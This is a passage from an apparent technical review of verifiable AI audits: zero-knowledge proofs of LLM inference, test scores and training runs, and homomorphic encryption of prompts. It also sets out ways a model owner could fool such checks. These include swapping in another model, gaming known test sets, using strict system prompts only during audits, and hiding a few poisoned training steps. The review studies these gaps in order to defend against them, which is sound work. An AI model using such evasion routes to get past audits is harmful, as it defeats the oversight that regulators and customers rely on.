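Supporting a new architecture also takes some engineering. Solberg had to add components for the newer Qwen3 models, which normalize queries and keys separately. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds its proofs from reusable operators.

### FlashProve and a 400-billion-weight model

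Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, using a version with 4-bit weights published by a third party. In such a model, the feed-forward step of a layer contains many alternative networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Maverick has about 400 billion weights, but each token uses only 16 or 17 billion of them.

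On one H100 with 24 processor cores, FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request, according to figures from the repository's performance guide cited in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). A batch of 64 reaches 123 but is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the guide. A request can have at most 1,024 tokens. At these rates, a single request of that length takes about a minute to prove, and a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes.

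Before FlashProve, only one system had proved Maverick's output, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Per token, FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster with full batches and about 900 times faster with a single request. Three design choices explain much of the speed.

The prover's work grows with the number of weights each token uses, rather than with the total number in the model. For Maverick, this removes about 96% of the multiplications by weights. The total saving is smaller because attention and the commitment to the full set of weights do not shrink. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many weights per token as Qwen3-32B, but in Sable's results Solberg took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of it, against 121.8 seconds for the larger model. A proof for a mixture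 of experts must also cover the router, since otherwise an owner could send tokens to whichever experts behave best. Sable's tests include a forged proof of this kind, which the verifier rejects.

FlashProve also generates its proofs after the model has answered. It can then process all the tokens of a finished text together, as DeepProve does, and combine many requests in one batch. Much of the work on the weights does not depend on the number of tokens, so proving 24 requests takes less than four times as long as proving one. A user who wants a proof with every reply would have to wait minutes for it, but an auditor can collect the answers during the day and the proofs overnight.

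Finally, the prover streams the weights from the host computer's memory. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the weights fill 232 gigabytes, almost three times the memory of the GPU. The prover sends them to the GPU in segments about the size of a layer, does the computation and cryptographic encoding for each segment, and frees the space for the next one. One GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory are therefore enough. Streaming would be wasteful for a single short request, but with a large batch each transfer serves thousands of tokens.

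The owner has to commit to the weights before the first proof. This takes about 39 minutes, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. That figure assumes that every batch holds 24 requests, since the commitment has enough hiding randomness for 688,127 batches. An auditor whose questions each depend on the last answer would have to send them one at a time, and would presumably use a whole batch for each. Hundreds of thousands of questions are still plenty for an audit, although proofs for customers would use up the same randomness.

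The table below shows FlashProve alongside zkLLM and Sable, using Solberg's measurements and comparisons and Razzaq's figures. The checking times are for a single processor core or thread.

| System and model | Weights used per token | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | – | – | Yes |
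| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 of 30.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 111 MB | 20 s | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16 of 401 billion | 1,024 | H100 | about 59 s | 18.8 MB | 21 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16 of 401 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | about 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s per request | Yes |

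With 24 threads, checking a FlashProve proof still takes 17 seconds, so extra processor cores hardly help. The auditor needs only the proof and a one-time download of 6.5 megabytes, and does not need a GPU or the model's weights. Recursion, in which a second proof certifies that the first one passes verification, could make proofs smaller still. Wang's system for a DeepSeek model uses recursion, and its final proofs are the same size however large the computation. Solberg plans a recursive version of Sable but has built only some of its parts.

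### What "70 to 95 times" measures

FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times depends on the baseline. The team compared it with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across runs and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. Song describes the baseline as prefill, in which the model processes existing text. Models do this much faster than they generate new text, so the overhead would be smaller if proving were compared with generating the same number of tokens.

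Solberg reports a lower overhead than FlashProve, 41 to 50 times for Qwen2.5-32B, but the baseline is an integer engine that Solberg wrote to match the proofs. The overhead is about 90 times against ordinary 8-bit serving software, and it would be about 200 times against that software's prefill alone. The reported overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17 times, largely because the integer engine generates text slowly with that model.

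A company that wanted to prove every reply at these rates would need many times the GPUs it has now. *AViD Workshop 2026* nevertheless describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, because researchers have been narrowing the gap between proving and inference for the past two years. An audit covers far fewer requests and does not need real-time proofs, so it could use the existing systems sooner.

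### How many tokens one proof certifies

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows. It establishes that this token is the model's greedy choice, meaning the one with the highest score. Press accounts mostly describe the proof as showing more than this, namely that a particular model produced a particular reply. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice.

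The figure of 110 tokens per second therefore covers all the tokens the prover processes, nearly all of which are context by default. Proving a batch of 24 full windows takes nearly four minutes and certifies 24 new tokens, about one every nine seconds. To certify a 300-token reply strictly, an owner would need 300 proofs, each with the text so far as input. At the batch rate for full windows, this would take about 46 minutes and produce 5.6 gigabytes of proofs.

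How much this matters depends on the test. For a multiple-choice question, an auditor can have the model answer with one letter, and a single default proof covers the result. But to test whether the model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, the auditor has to check the whole reply, and the looser setting may leave the owner some freedom to replace one likely token with another.

FlashProve does not check random sampling, so an audit that relies on it can miss a harmful answer that appears once in a hundred sampled attempts but never under greedy decoding. An owner can also cut a reply short, and the shortened reply still verifies. The auditor could detect this by asking for a default proof of the token that follows the last one. If that token is not the model's end-of-text marker, someone cut the reply. Sable avoids both problems because its proof covers every generated token,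 the stopping rule, and the random choices that follow from the seed.

The limit of 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, is about 750 English words. This is enough for exam questions but not for most tests of agents, which read files and call tools over many steps. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", in a passage Constantin quotes.

### What the team proved in Lean

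FlashProve has a stronger mathematical basis than most proof systems. Its team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec explains that the repository contains two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and a theorem guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness proof. It is slow, so a faster C++ verifier handles routine checks. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. An auditor could use the Lean verifier for the few results that matter most or that the owner disputes.

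Lean can check a proof, but only people can judge whether the theorem expresses the intended claim. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. 杨 reports that about 95% of the repository, nearly 400 megabytes, is Lean, and that Claude did most of the work. Readers can skip the proofs and focus on the definitions and theorem statements, using the repository's interactive visualizer.

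No formal proof covers the prover's code, and this affects the owner more than the auditor. The auditor is protected largely by theorems, and if the verifier is correct, even a badly broken prover cannot get a false claim accepted. But the prover also has to hide the weights by adding fresh randomness in the right places. A bug there could reveal a little about the weights in every proof while all the proofs continued to pass. The owner still relies on ordinary testing and code review to catch such bugs.

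### When the proved model is not the model on sale

FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of a model, while companies sell floating-point versions. The greedy token from FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed at 13.7% of positions. Some disagreement is normal in commercial practice. When Solberg compressed the same Qwen model with two common 8-bit methods, the compressed versions differed from the original at 4.5% and 6.1% of positions.

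If the proved model and the deployed one disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, they would produce the same ten tokens about half the time and the same hundred tokens less than once in a thousand attempts. The real agreement is probably better, since models' predictions tend to be more certain on their own text than on an encyclopedia article, but long replies are still likely to diverge.

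Two models can word their answers differently and be equally safe, so whether they behave alike matters more for an audit. Scores on standard tests may not show this. On school mathematics problems, Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B scored only 1.7 points below the original, but it began 527 of 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style that the original used in 92. A model's readiness to refuse harmful requests might also shift with as little effect on test scores, and FlashProve's evaluation includes no task benchmarks that could reveal such a change.

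More precise integers would narrow the gap in prediction quality but make proving slower. For Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys would remove about 37% of the gap. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. In Qwen3-32B, most of the gap comes instead from the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward step, so each model may need its own fix.

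A company could instead sell the integer model. Solberg's engine handles single requests slightly faster than ordinary 8-bit software. With 32 requests at once, it generates text at 79% of that software's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. The company would also have to accept the loss in accuracy for all its customers to make audits easier to verify.

Privacy is another argument for Song's sampled checks of the floating-point model. If the integer model disagrees with the reply a customer received, an honest owner cannot prove that reply. Whether a proof exists then depends on hidden activations, so each refusal leaks a little information about them, and the leaks add up over many requests.

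Song's method took more than an hour on a consumer GPU to prove a 152-token exchange with a model of only 0.6 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the inference. A newer version takes 450 seconds on a larger GPU, with about half as many samples. The tolerance for rounding errors must also match the software exactly. Under a default setting of PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, some matrix multiplications store partial sums with less precision than Song's rules allow. Although nobody had cheated, 2,268 of the 3,024 results that Song checked in two of the model's matrix products fell outside the tolerance, some by a factor of about 31. Changing that setting and computing the final token scores more precisely slowed the server by only 1% to 3%.

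### What reproducible inference would change

Floating-point models can give different results for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding, and even when people run open software on their own machines.

Rounding can cause this. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits. Adding 4 to 100 gives 104, which it rounds back to 100, and adding another 4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 100 + 8 = 108, which rounds to 110. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of their additions can depend on how many other requests they are processing at the same time. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that order can determine which one the model outputs.

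Bitwise-reproducible inference fixes the order of the additions so that the same input always gives the same bits. An early implementation lost about a fifth of its throughput, and later ones reportedly lose much less. The statement "this model gave this answer" then has one correct interpretation for the floating-point model too, as any exact proof requires. The proof would still take a lot of computation, because the prover would have to express every floating-point rounding in field arithmetic.

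The more immediate benefit is that anyone who has the weights can repeat a computation and compare the results bit for bit. This takes about as much computation as running the model again, far less than producing a proof. It does not solve the owner's problem, since the person who repeats the computation needs the weights or a machine that holds them. But it would work well in a secure room, where auditors could rerun a random selection of logged customer requests and check whether the company really sells the model they are examining.

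### Opening only part of the computation

An owner can prove inference much faster if the auditor accepts weaker soundness. In one such protocol, the owner runs the model and commits to the intermediate values with a Merkle tree. The auditor picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the owner opens only the entries on those paths. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but makes the proofs moderately larger.

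The method's security depends partly on the empirical assumption that two models that behave differently also produce visibly different intermediate values, so that checking a random path would reveal a substitute. Experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 support this assumption for common architectures. Opening entries reveals them to the auditor, so an owner with secret weights would need additional protection.

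The strength of a sampled check depends on how much of the computation is wrong. If a share σ is wrong and the auditor checks k random pieces, the chance of catching the error is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With half of the computation wrong, 20 samples miss the error about one time in a million. Song needs many more samples because the owner of a non-interactive proof can keep generating new proofs until the random samples miss every error. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts and requires the total chance of success to stay below 2^−40, which takes 105 samples in each of three parts of the computation. Catching an owner who gets only a tenth of the computation wrong takes 691 samples in each part, and proving takes 6.6 times as long.

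In an audit, the auditor can supply the random choices and ask many questions, so even a weak check can catch persistent cheating. If each cheated answer has a 1% chance of detection, an owner who cheats on all of 1,000 questions will almost certainly be caught, but one who cheats only on the five most revealing questions has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Detection also depends on which model the owner substitutes. To save money, a company may swap in a much smaller model, whose intermediate values look quite different from the original's. A company that wants to pass a safety audit would more likely use a lightly retrained copy of the original, which random samples are much less likely to detect.

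## Proving test scores and training history

To turn proofs of single answers into an audit, the owner has to prove many answers against one commitment and show how they combine into a score. Some audits also require proofs about training, for example to establish whether the training data included copyrighted images.

### From single answers to a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) demonstrated the first scheme of this kind that works for almost any neural network. The owner publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model on a benchmark, and proves that each answer came from the model with that hash. A customer who later doubts an answer they receive can challenge the owner to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

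The owner can publish every answer with its proof, which lets outsiders look for problems the overall score doesn't show, such as a face-recognition model failing more often on some groups. But competitors could train a copy of the model on the published answers. The owner can instead publish one further proof that covers all the answers and reveals only the score. That proof must also cover the grading, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard for generated code, because the code has to be run inside the proof.

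The models were tiny by today's standards:

| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| Small recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

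The proving key is a file of setup data that the owner must hold in memory, and its size limited which models could be proved more than proving time did. A nanoGPT proof covers one token, so proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would take more than three days. The newer FlashProve handles a model with 1.6 million times as many weights as nanoGPT and needs about ten seconds for each 1,024-token request when it proves requests in full batches.

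### A true score on a bad test

A valid proof shows that the model got the score, but the owner may have trained the model to pass that particular test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can provably score over 99% on a test set its owner knew in advance and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. It found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. The paper's remedy is test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The owner sees the prompts in a zero-knowledge audit, so the auditor needs either new questions each time or a way to keep the questions secret, such as a hardware enclave.

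*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, builds this into the order of its steps. Its name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training", but it proves a score, not the training itself.

1. The auditor chooses how to measure the model and which results would be acceptable.
2. The owner commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the owner.
4. The owner runs the model on them and proves the result.

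The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, added up over the text. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one given 90% adds 0.11. The auditor supplies the whole text, so the model doesn't have to generate anything, and the owner's work doesn't depend on how long training took. The same method can compare losses between two groups of people, or test whether the model has memorised a document, since a very low loss is a common sign of memorisation.

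It can also measure how likely the model is to produce a prewritten refusal. This is weaker evidence for a safety audit than the model's own replies, because a model may refuse in different words, or give the refusal a high probability and still sometimes comply.

For 512 tokens on one A100 GPU, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. The proving time per token for the 13-billion-weight model is only about a third lower than zkLLM's from 2024, so the main advance is in the protocol.

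An auditor who chooses the texts late can still measure the wrong thing. *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier work in which further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on its original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An owner could honestly prove the improvement on biomedical papers without revealing the higher loss on the original kind of text.

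### Asking questions about the training data

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to training data with a protocol called ZKAudit.

1. The owner commits to every item in the training set.
2. A public source of randomness determines the order in which training uses the items. Otherwise the owner could plant hidden behaviour in the model by choosing the order.
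3. The owner trains the model and proves each training step. A step runs the model on some data, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly.
4. The owner publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a function of the data and the weights. The owner computes it and returns the result with a proof.

Without the proof of training, the owner could commit to a clean dataset it never used and pass any audit of the data. The protocol also allows training to start from a public model someone else trained. In that case, the audit covers only the data the owner added.

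Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small image classifiers and on a film recommender with about a million weights. They estimated prices from the cost of renting cloud computers:

| Audit | What the owner proves | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Where an item ranks among 600 randomly chosen ones | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same, among 14,979 items | $10.59 |
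| Copyright | That no training image resembles the copyright holder's | $108 |
| Demographic balance | Summary statistics about the people in the data | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the owner trains again with different inputs | $8,456 |

The two censorship audits show how cost rises with precision. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a result five times as precise needs 25 times as many samples and costs about 25 times as much. The counterfactual audit is expensive because the owner has to prove two complete training runs. Even so, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that it costs only 0.07% of the $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison is a poor guide to the cost of auditing large models. The copyright audit covered 1,020 images at about ten cents each, and at that rate auditing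 a training set of a billion documents would cost $100 million. Today's faster provers should lower that considerably, but the price would still grow with the amount of data.

The integer arithmetic reduced accuracy only slightly, from 39.0% to 38.5% on photographs of skin diseases, from 80.4% to 79.7% on flowers, and from 50.4% to 49.8% on cars. The rounding needed care because a training step changes each weight by a very small amount, which crude rounding can erase. More precise numbers require larger lookup tables, and proving one step for a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision tested and 328 seconds at the highest. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full but only estimated the cost of proving all of it.

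ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture. It does not detect poisoned data, which someone has manipulated to give the model a hidden flaw. It also cannot show where the data came from. To audit a social network's ranking algorithm, for example, the auditor would need separate evidence that the posts are real and that the company prepared them correctly.

### Proving every step of training

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a very simple model, with about 1,000 weights. Kaizen, from 2024, proved training for an image classifier with 10 million weights but took almost 15 minutes per step, according to *zkLLMPoT*.

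Proving how a language model was trained is feasible if the training changes only a small part of the model. In LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a small set of added ones. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that speed, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove on one GPU. Memory is also a problem. Proving a single step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates 2.9 terabytes in total, and the proof can run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works through one layer at a time.

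*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. It combines the proofs for a whole run into one 4.1-megabyte proof, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues found no model size reported for these timings, so it is unclear how much faster the method is. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company doing the fine-tuning keeps sealed records, parts of which can be replayed later, so it does not have to prove every step.

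Fine-tuning proofs could be useful to auditors even though they leave out most of a model's history. If a company fine-tunes its audited base model for a customer, it could prove that the new version came from the audited weights and a particular dataset. The auditor would still have to test the new version, because fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

### Spot checks on a frontier training run

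Pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is far too large to prove in full. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving a random sample of steps. They mainly aim to enforce rules that depend on how much computation a training run uses, such as the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which currently relies on companies' own reports.

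1. Before training, the owner commits to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. During training, the owner's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the owner publishes the hashes in a chain.
3. A device on the cables between the machines hashes the traffic. This makes it much harder for the owner to invent records of a run that never took place.
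4. After training, the auditor freezes the chain and reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check.
5. For each of these steps, the owner loads the saved weights and repeats the computation. It then feeds the intermediate values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. Here the program compares the values with the published hashes and checks the arithmetic.

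Unlike the integer methods, this method would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs did. Sum-check does not work here because rounding would make an honest owner fail. The program instead recomputes 4,605 random entries of most matrix products. If at least 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10^20. The designers estimate that this takes about 82,000 times less work than checking every entry.

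Proving one full step of a model with 405 billion weights would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. The owner's other costs would come to 2% to 10% of the training budget, mostly for making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable. Storage may be harder than these estimates suggest. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would require 81 petabytes. The alternative is to save the weights less often and recompute the steps in between.

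How many steps does an auditor need to check? The formula for sampled proofs of inference applies here too, with f as the fraction of false steps and k as the number of random checks:

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the auditor detects the fraud about 95% of the time. With 1,000 checks, the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 23,000. For a run of 100,000 steps at $14,000 per check, the numbers are:

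| False steps | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% | Cost of those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | almost 100% | 29 | $0.4 million |
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | about 300 | $4.2 million |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | about 3,000 | $42 million |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 | $1.3 billion |

Sampling therefore works well against an owner who cheats on a large scale. An owner who hides much more computation than it declared must also either run many steps, which the device on the cables can count, or use a larger model, which would not match the committed architecture. If the owner secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps would use data outside the committed set, and seven random checks would detect this with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a computation limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. But sampling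 is likely to miss a few steps of training on forbidden data, which may be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour.

They also suggest a cheaper mix of checks for about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. It includes only ten full steps. If 1% of all steps were false, checking those ten alone would catch a false one less than 10% of the time. Most of the other checks cover a single operation or layer, so they catch a false step only if they fall on the part that is wrong.

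All of this is still at the design stage. The designers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. They call proving the backward pass, the step in which training works out how to change the weights, their riskiest milestone. Nobody has yet proved this step in a language model's native floating-point arithmetic.

The design covers only dense models, which have no separate experts. For a mixture of experts, the owner would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove them. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has generated itself, or training across several data centres. These gaps exclude much of current practice, including the training of Llama 4 Maverick.

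### Tying the audited model to the one on sale

To show that customers get the audited model, the owner also has to prove that the live service's answers come from the model in the same commitment. Song designed FlashProve-Next for this purpose.

Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a compromise in which the owner fully proves a fraction of its answers and records the rest in a chain of hashes, which an auditor can spot-check. Suppose a company serves a million answers a day and proves one in a thousand. At FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times, proving would raise its computing costs by roughly 7% to 10%. If the company used a different model for 1% of its answers, a day's random checks would almost certainly reveal it. If it did so for only 100 answers, perhaps those to one customer, the chance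 of detection would be less than 10%. The company must also be unable to predict which answers will be checked, or it could use the audited model only for those.

The challenges that South and colleagues propose help against targeted cheating, because the affected customer can choose which answers to question. They suggest charging customers for each challenge and rewarding them if the owner fails it. If a challenge costs $5 and one in a hundred exposes a false answer, the reward has to be at least $500 for customers to break even. South and colleagues concede that passing a challenge proves only that the owner has the committed model and that it can produce the answer. A different model may have produced the answer originally. This makes no difference to the customer who asked, but it weakens the evidence about everyone else's answers.

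Matching weights do not guarantee matching behaviour, either. Companies often put their own instructions before a customer's prompt, and these can make the same model more or less cautious. If the proof treats these instructions as a secret input, the owner could use strict ones during the audit and lax ones afterwards, and every proof would still be valid. The owner therefore has to commit to its instructions as well as its weights. If it changes either, the old score no longer applies and the auditor has to test the new version.

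## Running a model on encrypted data

A zero-knowledge proof hides the owner's weights, but the owner still reads every prompt. Homomorphic encryption can hide the prompts too, because only the holder of the secret key can read the encrypted data or the results. An audit could use it in two ways.

- **Encrypted prompts.** The auditor holds the key and sends encrypted prompts. The owner runs the model on them with its ordinary, readable weights and returns encrypted answers. The weights stay on the owner's computers.
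- **Encrypted weights.** The owner holds the key and gives the auditor an encrypted copy of the model. The auditor runs tests on its own computers without being able to read the weights, and the owner decrypts the results.

Five recent systems (Cachemir, AR-HE, Cerium, TurboFHE and THEMIS) show how fast language models run on encrypted data. All five encrypt only the prompts. Their designers mainly want to protect cloud customers, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents THEMIS, even treats the weights as public.

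Encrypting the prompts does not show which model the owner ran. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes servers that return wrong results, and Cachemir, AR-HE and THEMIS also assume a semi-honest server. An owner that can't read the prompts can't treat the dangerous ones differently, but it could still use a better-behaved model for the whole audit. To check for this, the auditor could mix in ordinary prompts and compare the answers with those that customers get.

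### Encrypting one number

All five systems use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works with approximate numbers, which suits neural networks. In a toy example, far too small to be secure, the modulus is 10,000 and the secret key s is 123. CKKS turns numbers into integers by multiplying them by a scale, here 100, so 7 becomes 700.

1. The auditor picks a random number a = 4,321 and a small error, 2.
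2. The auditor computes b = 700 + 2 − 4,321 · 123, which is 9,219 modulo 10,000. The ciphertext is the pair (9,219, 4,321).
3. To decrypt it, the auditor computes b + a·s = 9,219 + 531,483 = 540,702. Modulo 10,000 this is 702, which stands for 7.02.

The error is deliberate. Without it, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could solve for the key.

The owner can add two encrypted numbers by adding the pairs. Suppose the auditor also encrypts 3, with an error of −1, as (5,985, 2,718). The sum of the two ciphertexts is (5,204, 7,039), which decrypts to 1,001, or 10.01.

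Multiplication is harder. Multiplying 702 by a weight of 0.7, stored as 70, gives 49,140, which is larger than the modulus. CKKS therefore starts with a very large modulus. After each multiplication, the owner divides the ciphertext by the scale. This returns the numbers to their usual size but also shrinks the modulus by the same factor. Eventually the modulus is too small for another multiplication.

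Cryptographers use levels to count the multiplications a ciphertext can still undergo. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a refreshed ciphertext has up to 13 levels of about 41 bits each. The limit applies only to multiplications that depend on one another, so the owner can perform thousands of independent multiplications and add up the results using a single level.

### Packing thousands of numbers together

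Real CKKS replaces the two integers of the toy version with two polynomials, so that one ciphertext can hold a long list of numbers, each in its own slot. Cachemir's polynomials have 2^16 = 65,536 coefficients, which gives 32,768 slots, and the modulus has 1,763 bits. One ciphertext therefore takes up to

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 231 million bits ≈ 29 MB

The 32,768 numbers would take up about 66 KB unencrypted, at two bytes each, so encryption makes them up to 440 times larger. The expansion is usually smaller, because about two thirds of the modulus is used for bootstrapping and other internal steps. With only the 13 usable levels, a ciphertext takes up just under 10 MB, about 150 times the unencrypted size.

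The owner can add packed ciphertexts slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, and rotate a ciphertext so that every number moves along by the same number of slots. The owner cannot directly pick out a single number, so matrix multiplication has to use whole diagonals of the matrix. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). To multiply the matrix by an encrypted vector (5, 6), the owner multiplies (1, 4) by the vector slot by slot, which gives (5, 24), and multiplies (2, 3) by the rotated vector (6, 5), which gives (12, 15). Adding these two encrypted results gives an encryption of the answer, (17, 39).

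1. Multiply the vector by the main diagonal (1, 4), which gives (5, 24).
2. Rotate the vector by one slot to get (6, 5), and multiply it by the other diagonal (2, 3), which gives (12, 15).
3. Add the two results to get (17, 39), the correct product.

In Llama-3-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, a token's vector has 4,096 numbers, which would fill only one eighth of the slots in a Cachemir ciphertext. Yu and colleagues fill the ciphertext with eight interleaved copies of the vector, so that each multiplication handles eight of the matrix's diagonals. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications and 52 rotations, compared with 8,254 multiplications and 252 rotations with a single copy.

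The weights also have to be encoded as polynomials, even though the owner doesn't encrypt them. Llama-3-8B takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but it would take 112 terabytes when encoded for Cerium. Jayashankar and colleagues reduce this to 982 gigabytes without losing information by exploiting repeated patterns in the encoded weights.

Encoding the weights as they are needed saves memory but takes time. When Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B with a packing method adapted from THOR, an earlier system for the small language model BERT, preparing the weights took 64% of the time spent on matrix products. Their own method reuses each encoded piece of the weights for several ciphertexts, which helped cut the time for the whole model from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

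### Bootstrapping

When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the owner has to refresh it by bootstrapping. The owner first reinterprets the same ciphertext under a much larger modulus. In the toy example, b + a·s is then 540,702 instead of 702, because the old modulus no longer removes the extra 540,000. The owner can't see this number, so it has to remove the multiple of 10,000 under encryption, using a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division.

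Bootstrapping itself takes many multiplications. In Cachemir, it uses 15 levels: four to rearrange the data, eight to approximate the remainder, and three to put the data back. The modulus has to be large enough for these 15 levels and the 13 left for the model.

Yu and colleagues timed operations at level 13 on an A100 GPU. Multiplying a ciphertext by weights took 0.18 milliseconds, multiplying two ciphertexts took 0.82, a rotation took 0.61, and a bootstrap to that level took 126. A bootstrap to level 1 takes only 51 milliseconds, and the other operations are also faster at low levels. Bootstrapping only as high as the next few steps require can therefore save time. Cachemir includes a search for where to bootstrap, and to what level, to minimize running time.

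### One transformer layer under encryption

The table shows one layer of Llama-3-8B as Cachemir generates a token with 512 tokens of context. Llama's activation function is SiLU, which turns x into x/(1 + e^(−x)). The times are for one A100 and exclude bootstraps, except in the row that totals them.

| Step | Operation | Level | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Ciphertext × weights | 4 | 0.15 |
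| Position encoding and cache update | Ciphertext × known numbers | 3 | 0.01 |
| Attention scores | Ciphertext × ciphertext | 2 | 0.09 |
| Softmax | Polynomials | Bootstrap from 0 to 9 | 0.02 |
| Mixing the values | Ciphertext × ciphertext | 2 | 0.04 |
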